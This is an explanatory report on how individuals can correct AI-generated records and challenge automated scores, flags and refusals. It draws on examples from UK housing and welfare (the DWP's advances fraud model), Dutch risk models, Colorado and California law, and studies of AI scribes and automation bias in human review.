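The American procedure changes a score only by correcting the data behind it. It probably wouldn't cover a landlord's own AI summary of papers the applicant sent in, since no agency supplied the summary. Corrections also often make little practical difference. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, about a fifth got at least one correction after disputing errors, but only about 5% had errors serious enough to risk worse loan terms.

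### Colorado's right to correct data

From January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to correct data after an adverse outcome that software materially influenced. The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed requires the organisation to explain, on request, how a person can obtain her data and correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" that the organisation used in the decision. Corrections follow the state's older privacy act, which normally gives a company 45 days to respond. The new right also covers job applicants and employees, whom the older act excludes.

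The new law doesn't require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the tenant had applied to a private landlord with the same software, she could have asked the landlord to correct an entry reading "medical evidence: none", but couldn't have made the landlord change her score of 42.

Unlike Article 16 of the GDPR, the Act doesn't mention incomplete data, so she should describe the gap as a false statement wherever she can. If the software made no entry about medical evidence, her request is weaker, but she could still argue that the record as a whole is materially inaccurate.

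Correction and reconsideration are separate requests under the Act, and a person who wants a new decision has to make both. The organisation must offer reconsideration only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that the Act doesn't place on correction.

### How often AI-written records are wrong

The best evidence on errors in generated records comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. The physicians found that 18% omitted something they would have included and 11.5% contained something nobody had said. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another listed a spouse's anxiety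 medication as the patient's. The physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

The final records should have been better than these drafts, but among 960 notes with data on editing, physicians had left 14.9% exactly as the software wrote them. That wasn't necessarily careless, since they reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they checked. The physicians were volunteers who judged notes of their own consultations, usually within hours. They would have found it much harder to spot an omission months later.

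The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) examined a more controlled test, in which Ontario's procurement agency gave every supplier the same two simulated consultations and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. Of the 20 scribes the agency approved, 12 recorded the wrong drug, nine invented information and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Two recordings are too few to estimate how often such errors happen in practice, but the results show that official approval is little guarantee of accuracy. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a supplier's score, and a supplier could get zero for it and still be approved.

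Some errors arise because software misinterprets conversation. *One note in three* (2026) examined three commercial AI scribes. In one of its test consultations, described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then decided on a wrist brace instead, but the note recorded the splint as applied. All three products wrote fluent notes, so a reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt them.

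Patients sometimes catch errors that clinicians miss. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient was told of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after an AI scribe left the word "null" out of the test result. Another scribe wrongly recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The patient knows whether that conversation happened, but can correct the note only after seeing it.

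American patients can ask a provider to amend their records under the health privacy law HIPAA. The provider has 60 days to act and can take 30 more. It may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, and the patient can then add a statement of disagreement.

In social work, the person described in the notes may be unable to check them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription in 17 local authorities. The sample was 39 social workers and managers, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company. *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker's (2026) piece for the institute, reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking a record and others spent hours. They had caught serious errors, including false reports of suicidal thoughts. The interviews can't show how many errors they missed, but such a false report could influence a decision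 about someone's care or children.

Errors of emphasis are the hardest to correct. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared language models' summaries of the records of 617 older people in London with their summaries of the same records with the gender swapped. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but the results do show that the choice of model can matter. A woman whose summary understates her needs may find no false sentence in it. She can ask to have the summary completed and add her own description, though she would probably do better to have it withdrawn.

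Screening doesn't remove all doubt either. In the asylum pilot, the Home Office surveyed officials who had used only the screened summaries. Of the 26 who replied, 23% (only about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries' information. The survey doesn't show whether their doubts were justified.

### Keeping the first draft

Overwriting a summary to correct it destroys the best evidence of what the official read, and automatic deletion can have the same effect. *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (Gordon, 2026) explains that most AI scribe systems delete the recording and their copy of the note after a set period, so a patient who disputes a note should immediately ask the clinic to keep both.

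Software can now draft police reports from body-camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Under a 2025 California law, *Penal Code section 13663*, police agencies must require every such report to name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the law, says that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can then see which parts the officer wrote.

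Suppose a police report drafted by AI says that a man reached for his waistband, but the video doesn't show it. If the sentence is in the first draft, the software introduced it and the officer failed to remove it. If it appears only in the final version, the officer added it. The man needs a different line of questioning in each case, and he can't tell which case applies without the first draft.

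Under the law, the draft is also not the officer's statement, so the defence probably can't present a sentence he deleted as something he once claimed, which seems fair. The section doesn't give the man a right to see the draft, so he would have to obtain it through the ordinary disclosure rules in his case. It doesn't apply to housing or benefit offices, but they could easily keep drafts too, since storing a page of text costs almost nothing.

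### From a corrected file to a new decision

Article 16 covers only data, so the refusal stands until the office withdraws it or another body overturns it. The office could add her letter to the record, tell her that the record is now accurate and do nothing more. Her request for a correction also doesn't extend the appeal deadline. She should ask for a correction and a new decision in the same letter: "Please correct my record, then decide my application again on the corrected record."

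The office has reasons not to reopen a decision after every correction, since many corrections are trivial and another family may already have moved into the flat. But it can recalculate the score to find out whether this error mattered. If the letter raises her score from 42 to 67, the office would struggle to justify leaving the refusal in place. English law gives it some room to reopen the decision, since the Court of Appeal held in *Porteous* (2004) that a council could revisit a homelessness decision based on a fundamental mistake of fact.

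For the omitted medical letter, the full sequence would be:

1. **Keep the old version.** The office saves the summary, category, score and refusal letter as they were, marks them as withdrawn and stops staff from using them for new decisions.
2. **Fix the source.** It adds the medical letter to the application and finds out why the software missed it. If the scan was unreadable, it makes a new one.
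3. **Withdraw or regenerate the summary.** A person compares any new summary with the letter and the rest of the application.
4. **Redo what depended on it.** The office assigns the category again and recalculates the score, which comes to 67.
5. **Tell those who received it.** Anyone who has the old summary or score gets the correction.
6. **Decide again.** An officer reads the letter itself and makes a new decision.

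The tenant has to get the old version first because the later steps may overwrite it. If the office wants to delete it as inaccurate, the tenant can use Article 18 to have it kept for a legal claim.

Regenerating the summary is risky because the same software may skip the same letter again, and a new summary that looks different can give the false impression that the problem is fixed. Withdrawing the summary is often simpler. In the asylum pilot, officials handled the cases with withdrawn summaries in the usual way. The tenant's application is probably short enough for an officer to read in full.

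Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the office must pass a correction on to each recipient of the data unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If she asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. A housing association that received her score would be a recipient, but the office's own staff generally would not, because the Court held in *Pankki S* that employees acting on their employer's instructions are not recipients. The office still has a general duty to keep its data accurate, so it should also correct the copies in its other systems. Otherwise the old score could return when databases exchange records.

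The new decision should also restore what she lost because of the mistake. If the office ranks urgent applicants by date and gives her the date of the correction, she will rank below people who applied after her, even though her record is now accurate. She should ask the office to use the date of her original application. The office should also look for other applications with scanned letters that the software skipped, because those tenants may not know there is anything to correct.

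## How can someone challenge a priority score, a risk flag or a category?

Suppose the software makes the same mistakes and scores the tenant's application 42, but this time the housing office puts the application in a queue instead of refusing it. She has no refusal to appeal, and if she telephones, the office can truthfully tell her that it is still considering her application.

An applicant's place in the queue can still decide the outcome. Suppose the office has 12 flats each month and offers them in order of points. Ten go to new applicants who score 60 or more. That leaves two a month for people below 60, and 150 of them have more points than the tenant. She would wait 75 months, or just over six years, and longer if other new applicants also join the queue above her. With her correct score of 67, she would probably have a flat within a month or so.

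A fraud flag can delay a payment while an official checks the claim, a wrong category can send a case through the wrong procedure, and a low score can mean that a manager never opens a job application. People often don't know that any sorting took place. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that, according to an internal assessment of the DWP's letter scanner, people whose letters it scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Someone whose letter the scanner missed therefore can't ask why nobody dealt with it sooner.

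### Whether a place in a queue is a decision

The ICO's draft guidance uses "decision" broadly, to cover a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. Software that ranks applicants can therefore make decisions even if nobody sends a decision letter. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, gives the example of hospital software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The ICO treats this sorting as a solely automated decision if no human is meaningfully involved.

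This gives the tenant in the queue a better claim to human intervention than the tenant with a signed refusal, because nobody looked at her place in the queue before it took effect. The officer who refused the other tenant had at least read the summary and score.

The office might reply that an officer will eventually read every application and make the real decision then. The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily misjudge whether a human was involved at the right point. For someone facing a six-year wait, the ranking matters more than the officer's final decision. But a court might not accept that a short wait has a significant effect.

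The argument is weaker for a fraud flag that sends a case straight to an official, because the official decides before anyone loses money. Many flags also fall outside the ICO's guidance, which EPIC, an American privacy group, criticises for addressing "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making.

### The UK model that flags benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment but can ask for an advance. Since May 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model to flag advance requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. An official then approves or declines each flagged request.

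According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's assessment of the model's fairness, the referral that official sees carries no risk rating and doesn't reveal that a model produced it. The DWP also mixes in requests from a random control group, so the official can't assume that every referral is suspicious. This is a sensible precaution against rubber-stamping, but it also means the official can't tell a claimant whether a model picked her request, so she has to ask the department.

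The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred different groups, and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that the official refused the advance:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
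| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The model referred young claimants more often, but officials also refused a larger share of the young claimants they saw, so the higher referral rate had some basis. It was less justified for people aged 55 to 65, whose referrals were correct much less often. A group's rate of mistaken referrals is its referral rate multiplied by the share of referrals that officials cleared. Both were higher for people aged 55 to 65 than for people aged 35 to 44, so the model must have referred the older group by mistake more than 2.8 times as often.

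The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Officials refused about the same share of referrals for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, which suggests that the flags were about equally well founded. But the model mistakenly referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, because it referred so many more of them. All these figures assume that officials were right whenever they refused. If officials were harsher towards one group, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was.

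The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and said it would retrain the model. It noted that when the model flagged claimants and an official then approved their advances, they waited a median of one day longer for their money. The median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out claimants whom officials wrongly refused.

Claimants did not uncover these disparities through appeals. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an earlier internal analysis, which showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then drew on the charity's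 evidence when it criticised the DWP, and that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias.

The model's direct savings were less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused, according to a letter from the department's most senior official (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. Such a small saving makes it harder to argue that the disparities are proportionate, as a critic argues in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The DWP can reply that the model finds 2.9 times as much fraud per check as random selection, so dropping it would mean either more fraud or more checks on honest people.

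In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave no referral figures. The reply may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests to an employee for checking first, but a claimant learns very little from it.

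The DWP is now testing a second model, which helps choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. Most reviews therefore already put people through the process without finding an error. The figure does not cover the new model, which might do better.

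### Two Dutch systems

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose childcare benefit applications for manual checks. Non-Dutch nationality could raise an application's score. Officials received the high-scoring applications but no explanation of the scores. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament spent years exposing what happened to the families the authority pursued. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. The government resigned in January 2021.

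The model was only part of the scandal, because the benefit's rules were also harsh. The authority could demand back a whole year's money over a small mistake, so being selected for a check was far more dangerous than a one-day delay. How much protection people need against a flag depends largely on what the flag leads to.

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that chose welfare applications for investigation. The city stated in its public register that the model used 15 data points and that an enforcement employee would check the applications it selected. The city revised the model after tests showed bias, but a pilot on real applications still showed some biases, including one against women, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city found the system neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

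MIT Technology Review (2025) reports that, after a public records request, Amsterdam released several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The city had corrected the bias it found in testing but still got biased results with live applicants, so testing before launch can't replace measuring bias afterwards. Many organisations have less to release. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

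### Routes that don't need a refusal

The tenant in the queue still has several ways to act, and they need very different evidence:

| Route | What she needs | What she might get |
|---|---|---|
| Request to reclassify or expedite | The wrong fact or label, and proof that waiting will harm her | A new category or place in the queue |
| Complaint about delay | Dates, the office's own target times and copies of her reminders | A date, an apology or sometimes compensation |
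| Objection to profiling | Reasons arising from her own situation | An end to the profiling, or a justification for it |
| Discrimination claim | Figures showing that the system disadvantages a group she belongs to | Compensation or a change of practice |
| Challenge to the system | Policies, impact assessments and test results | A changed or withdrawn tool |

She should start with the request to reclassify, because it depends only on her own papers. She can word it like her request to correct the file, but should ask for a new place in the queue instead of a new decision. If she doesn't know the category, she can ask what it is first.

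She can complain about the delay without knowing that software was involved. But the office may answer, correctly, that her wait is normal for someone with 42 points, without addressing whether her category is right. She should therefore complain about both the delay and the category. If the office refuses to change anything, an ombudsman or court may be able to consider the delay.

People also have a less well-known right to object to profiling. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that this right, in Article 21 of the UK GDPR, applies when a public body uses personal data for a public task, whether or not the decision is solely automated. If someone objects, the body must stop using their data in this way unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override their interests. The report argues that a person therefore has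 to review at least the practice, though not necessarily the individual case. It also advises councils to check whether a resident who says an AI output is wrong is in effect objecting, so residents need not cite Article 21.

She should say what she wants instead, such as having an officer read her application and then place it in the queue. Otherwise the office might stop profiling her and leave her with no priority. An objection is much less likely to stop a fraud check, because the organisation will probably have compelling grounds to continue. UK law also lets it set an objection aside where complying would hamper the prevention of crime.

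### Why one person can rarely show a pattern

Under the UK's Equality Act, a practice that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't show that it is proportionate. This disadvantage is hard to prove. A 60-year-old whose advance arrives late knows only about her own flag, which isn't enough because even a fair model would flag some honest 60-year-olds. She needs to know how many people of each age made requests, how many the model flagged, and how many of those an official cleared. A charity that collects fifty complaints from people in their sixties has the same problem, because it hears only from people who had trouble.

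Sometimes the organisation can't produce the figures either. The DWP tests a protected characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have given the information. Too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions, so the department measured only age. It could not say whether the model treated men and women, or different ethnic groups, differently.

The DWP's assessment also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic. This is a strange reading of the Equality Act, which includes nationality in its definition of race. A non-UK claimant could therefore use the department's published figures to support a race discrimination claim. If the facts suggest discrimination, the DWP would have to show that there was none, though it would still have a respectable argument that its checks were proportionate.

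Someone who challenges the system itself doesn't need to prove what happened in an individual case. Public bodies in Great Britain must consider how their practices affect equality, and they can't hand that duty to a supplier. Shoosmiths cites a 2020 Court of Appeal judgment about police facial recognition in South Wales. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal the details needed to test the software for bias. The court found the refusal understandable but held that it didn't enable the police to meet their own duty. Suppliers of welfare software can also withhold information. GIJN, an investigative journalism network, reports that NNIT, which develops fraud models for Denmark's welfare system, cited confidentiality when researchers asked about its contracts.

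The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, sought judicial review of a Home Office tool that sorted visa applicants into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officials made the decisions but gave red applications more scrutiny. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before the court could rule. The group did not have to show that any particular applicant would have received a visa without the tool, but the withdrawal left no judgment for later claimants to rely on.

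### Would openness help fraudsters?

Organisations have good reason to keep some fraud criteria secret. If the DWP announced that it checked every request from a phone number that appeared on another claim, fraudsters would buy more SIM cards to avoid the check. The department told IBTimes UK that some criteria in its new trial must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Section 31 of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets public bodies withhold information if releasing it would hamper crime prevention, unless the public interest favours disclosure.

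The DWP interprets that exemption broadly. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's entry in the public register, withholds the model's architecture, training data and version, and how often the department uses it. It also withholds the "model name", although the entry's title appears to give it. The version number, at least, seems unlikely to help a fraudster. Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) found that only 11 of the register's 125 records mentioned fraud in March 2026.

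Secrecy makes most sense for signals that a fraudster can easily change, such as a phone number. Statistics on how the model treats different groups are much less useful to fraudsters. The DWP published its figures even though a fraudster could perhaps learn from them to pose as a 40-year-old, so it evidently thought that risk was small enough to accept.

One compromise is to disclose the category but not the rule. This works for the tenant, because "general enquiry" is enough to show her the mistake. It works badly for a fraud flag, because an honest claimant can't do much with "high risk" and a real fraudster learns to try again with different details. The department could instead tell the claimant what she has to prove, for example that she lives at the address on her claim. This lets an honest claimant clear herself, and it reveals little because the official has to ask for that proof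 anyway to carry out the check.

After a check ends, organisations could also tell claimants that their claim was selected, and that some claims are selected at random and others by risk. Claimants who were cleared would learn why their money was late. A fraudster who passed the check would learn only that someone had looked at his claim, which he probably already knew from the questions he was asked.

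A watchdog can inspect the rule on the public's behalf. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into reports that the advances model discriminated by nationality. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the department showed IMA staff classified information, including during a visit. The staff were satisfied that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor, which a claimant could hardly have established alone. The IMA closed the matter in August 2026.

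However, a model can refer foreign nationals more often without using nationality, because other details, such as a short record of UK addresses, may correlate with it. The IMA discussed the DWP's fairness assessment with the department and concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage. That may be right, since the published figure covers all non-UK nationals and the rate for EU citizens could be lower. But the IMA can't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how it reconciled its conclusion with a referral rate 2.27 times as high.

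### A workable design

The housing office could prevent most of the harm by telling people how it has classified them. An automatic message might read: "We have classed your application as a general enquiry. It has 42 points, and we have no medical evidence from you. If this is wrong, reply to this message." The tenant would have caught the mistake on the first day.

Some people will contest a correct category, and if officers have to reread every file, urgent cases will wait longer. The office can limit the work by asking the person to point out the wrong fact or supply the missing document, and having an officer check that first. It shouldn't charge a fee or require a special form, because someone who needs urgent rehousing may struggle with either.

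The office should also set a maximum wait, so that an officer reads every application within, say, eight weeks, whatever its score. It could instead add points for waiting. At one point a week, the tenant would rise from 42 to 60 in 18 weeks even if nobody noticed the mistake. Neither method creates more flats. Points for waiting will also sometimes put someone who has waited longer ahead of someone in greater need, so a deadline is safer if the office has the staff to meet it.

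A maximum wait for a fraud check could mean that the department pays unless the official has found a reason to refuse by the deadline. The department would lose some money to fraudsters whose claims took longer to investigate. The loss on each Universal Credit advance would be limited, because an advance can't exceed the claimant's estimated first payment.

Finally, officers should read a random sample of low-priority applications in full. If they read only high-scoring applications, they will not find urgent cases that the software ranked too low. The software may also keep making this mistake if the supplier retrains it on the applications that officers read.

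Suppose officers read 300 randomly chosen low-priority applications and find that 12 are urgent. The best estimate is that 4% of the low-priority pile is urgent, though the true figure probably lies between 2% and 7%. If they find none, the office can be about 95% confident that the true figure is below 1%. A sample of 50 would take less work but give a much less precise estimate, since finding two urgent cases would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The officers shouldn't know which applications come from the random sample, or they may read them less carefully.

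The DWP already does something similar when it sends a random sample of low-risk advance requests to officials to find fraud the model misses. It also samples benefit claims every year to estimate fraud and error. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. The estimates include £1.2 billion that claimants did not receive because of official mistakes, which a search for fraud would not be designed to find.

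A sample won't help a tenant whose application isn't in it, so the office also needs the maximum wait. But the sample can reveal mistakes that affect people who never complain, including those too ill to answer a message about their category.

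## What makes a human review more than a repeat of the first decision?

Suppose the housing office agrees to review its refusal of the tenant's application, and a second officer opens her file. He first sees the summary, the category, the score of 42 and his colleague's refusal. If he starts from these, he will probably refuse her again, and the office can then truthfully tell her that two people have considered her application. How much his review adds depends on what he reads, the order he reads it in, and whether he can change the result.

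### When people follow AI and when they correct it

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight on about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending choices, some with advice from an AI system programmed to be fair and others with advice from one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. People who chose without AI showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

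*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened job applications with simulated AI advice. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. In some conditions the advice swayed even people who thought it was poor. A reviewer may therefore sincerely believe that he ignored the AI's advice when it influenced him.

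Experienced reviewers are better at catching AI errors, but they still miss many. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers planted wrong suggestions in 12 of the last 40 images, probably a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, because people have less reason to expect them.

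Fluent text from a language model can mislead trained people too. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave a model's suggestions on six diagnostic cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the group with sound suggestions.

People also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those who could not. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Simply telling reviewers to distrust AI would make them ignore good advice more often.

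An older study of real decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so the tool showed the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown with the scores the tool should have shown, and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

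The screeners had heard the caller's account before they saw a score, and they could look up the family's records. The radiologists also had the original evidence, but they saw it together with the suggestion. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two groups did very different work, but it fits a broader finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better. An officer who opens the envelope is certainly better than the housing software at noticing the medical letter.

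The first officer's refusal may influence the reviewer about as much as the AI's score does, so hiding only the score wouldn't be enough to make the review independent. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert.

It is also hard to tell from real cases whether a reviewer has deferred. EDPS reports that police in Durham, England, frequently followed the recommendations of a tool that predicted reoffending, although officers had the final say. The officers may have trusted the tool too much or agreed with it for good reasons. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies this as a legal problem, because proving that AI distorted someone's judgement requires some idea of what the undistorted decision would have been. In hiring, for example, people can reasonably disagree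 about what a fair result is, and a reviewer who must protect candidates' rights isn't bound by the supplier's chosen statistical measure of fairness. The tenant's case is easier, because whether she sent a letter is a matter of fact.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

*The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights that governments have proposed: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI decisions in advance, and to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. The UK and Colorado have chosen the right to contest. California's default is the right to opt out, but businesses may offer the right to contest instead.

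In the UK, the ICO's draft guidance says that human intervention "cannot be tokenistic". The organisation should give the reviewer all the data and original facts that the system used, and the reviewer should also consider any supporting material from the person challenging the decision. The reviewer needs the same authority and training as an official whose involvement before a decision counts as meaningful. As with a data request, the organisation has one month to act, or up to three in some cases.

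The draft refers to the original facts "that your ADM system used", which did not include the medical letter. An office that read this phrase literally could give the reviewer everything except the document that matters. The duty to consider the person's own evidence solves this problem, but only if she knows to send the letter again.

This safeguard applies only to solely automated decisions, so the office may answer that an officer decided her case. She may not need to show otherwise, because English housing law lets people who apply for council housing ask for a review of a decision about the facts of their case, whether a person or a machine got the facts wrong.

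If she had applied to a private landlord in Colorado, the state's definition of human review would have suited her better. Colorado's Act requires the reviewer to be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand its purpose, limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence", so reading only a summary of the letter is not enough.

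The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules added that the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, wherever feasible. The draft distinguished two kinds of failure. If the software had malfunctioned, the company could correct it and run the process again. If the software had lacked important information, the reviewer would probably have to consider the person's evidence directly. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a lease because of rule violations, but its data omit that an investigation had cleared the resident of some of them. Auditing the software would not help, because it would still lack that information. The tenant's missing letter could count as either kind of failure, but she should insist that the reviewer consider it directly, because software that skipped the letter once may skip it again.

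Some reviews under the August draft would involve no fresh judgement. In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card because her credit score is too low, and the reviewer only confirms that the software worked as intended. This seems reasonable for a store card, but it would not help a customer who complains that the threshold is unfair.

The Colorado right exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Mondaq, under the October draft this depended on the harm to the person, whether it was reversible, the value of the available evidence, the company's size, and the cost and feasibility of a review. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. A company could rebut the presumption by showing that a review was impossible or couldn't change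 the outcome. Under the adopted rules, as National Law Review describes them, a company that refuses a review on these grounds must give specific evidence. That should prevent companies from refusing with a standard letter that cites cost. The October draft gave companies 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to finish the review.

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October hearing on the rules disagreed about whether to judge if a review was meaningful by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changed the outcome. The August draft had treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. But individual outcomes are weak evidence, because a careful reviewer will often find that a refusal was right, and a careless one may reverse a sound decision to get rid of a complaint. A reviewer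 who never changes anything in hundreds of cases still deserves a closer look.

In California, people can normally opt out before a business uses covered technology to make a significant decision about them. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's note, the business then probably needs a second process that works without the technology. It can avoid this by letting people appeal to a human reviewer instead. The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and consider what the person sends in support.

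An appeal is cheaper for the business than an opt-out, because only people who receive a bad result and object will use it. It is less attractive to the applicant, because she has to overcome an existing refusal, whereas if she opts out, a human reads her application with no earlier result in view. But with an appeal she doesn't have to guess in advance whether the software will treat her badly. And since California's rules cover only decisions that no human properly supervised, the appeal may be the first time anyone reads her application.

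### A review procedure

These laws say a good deal about who the reviewer should be and little about the order in which he should work. The experiments suggest that the order matters. A sound review could run as follows:

1. Someone who took no part in the first decision carries out the review. Schoorman (1988) found that supervisors who had favoured hiring an employee later rated that employee more highly, which suggests that people defend their earlier choices. English law on homelessness reviews already requires a reviewing officer to be senior to the first one and uninvolved in the original decision.
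2. The reviewer reads the original documents before he sees any AI output or the first decision, and writes down a provisional view. This step has the most direct experimental support.
3. He reads the person's objections and any new evidence, and lists the points he has to answer. This rests on fairness and common sense more than on experiments, since he can't weigh a letter he hasn't seen.
4. He then opens the summary, category, score and first decision, and explains every difference between them and his own view.
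5. He has authority to change the result, and his managers do not penalise him for doing so. EDPS warns that people may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. The case for this step rests mainly on judgement.
6. He has enough time. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that extra time, along with an explanation, helped people move away from wrong suggestions about which the AI had low confidence. How many minutes a housing review needs is a matter of judgement.
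7. He gives written reasons that answer each point on his list. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flight task when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy, so the reviewer should know about this duty before he starts.
8. He records what he read, when he read it, what he changed and why. A log doesn't improve the decision directly, but without one nobody can check whether he followed the other steps.

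The evidence for the second step comes from *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings at once, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, and the extra step did not slow them down. But they evidently became attached to their provisional answers, since they were less likely to agree with the AI even when it was right, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

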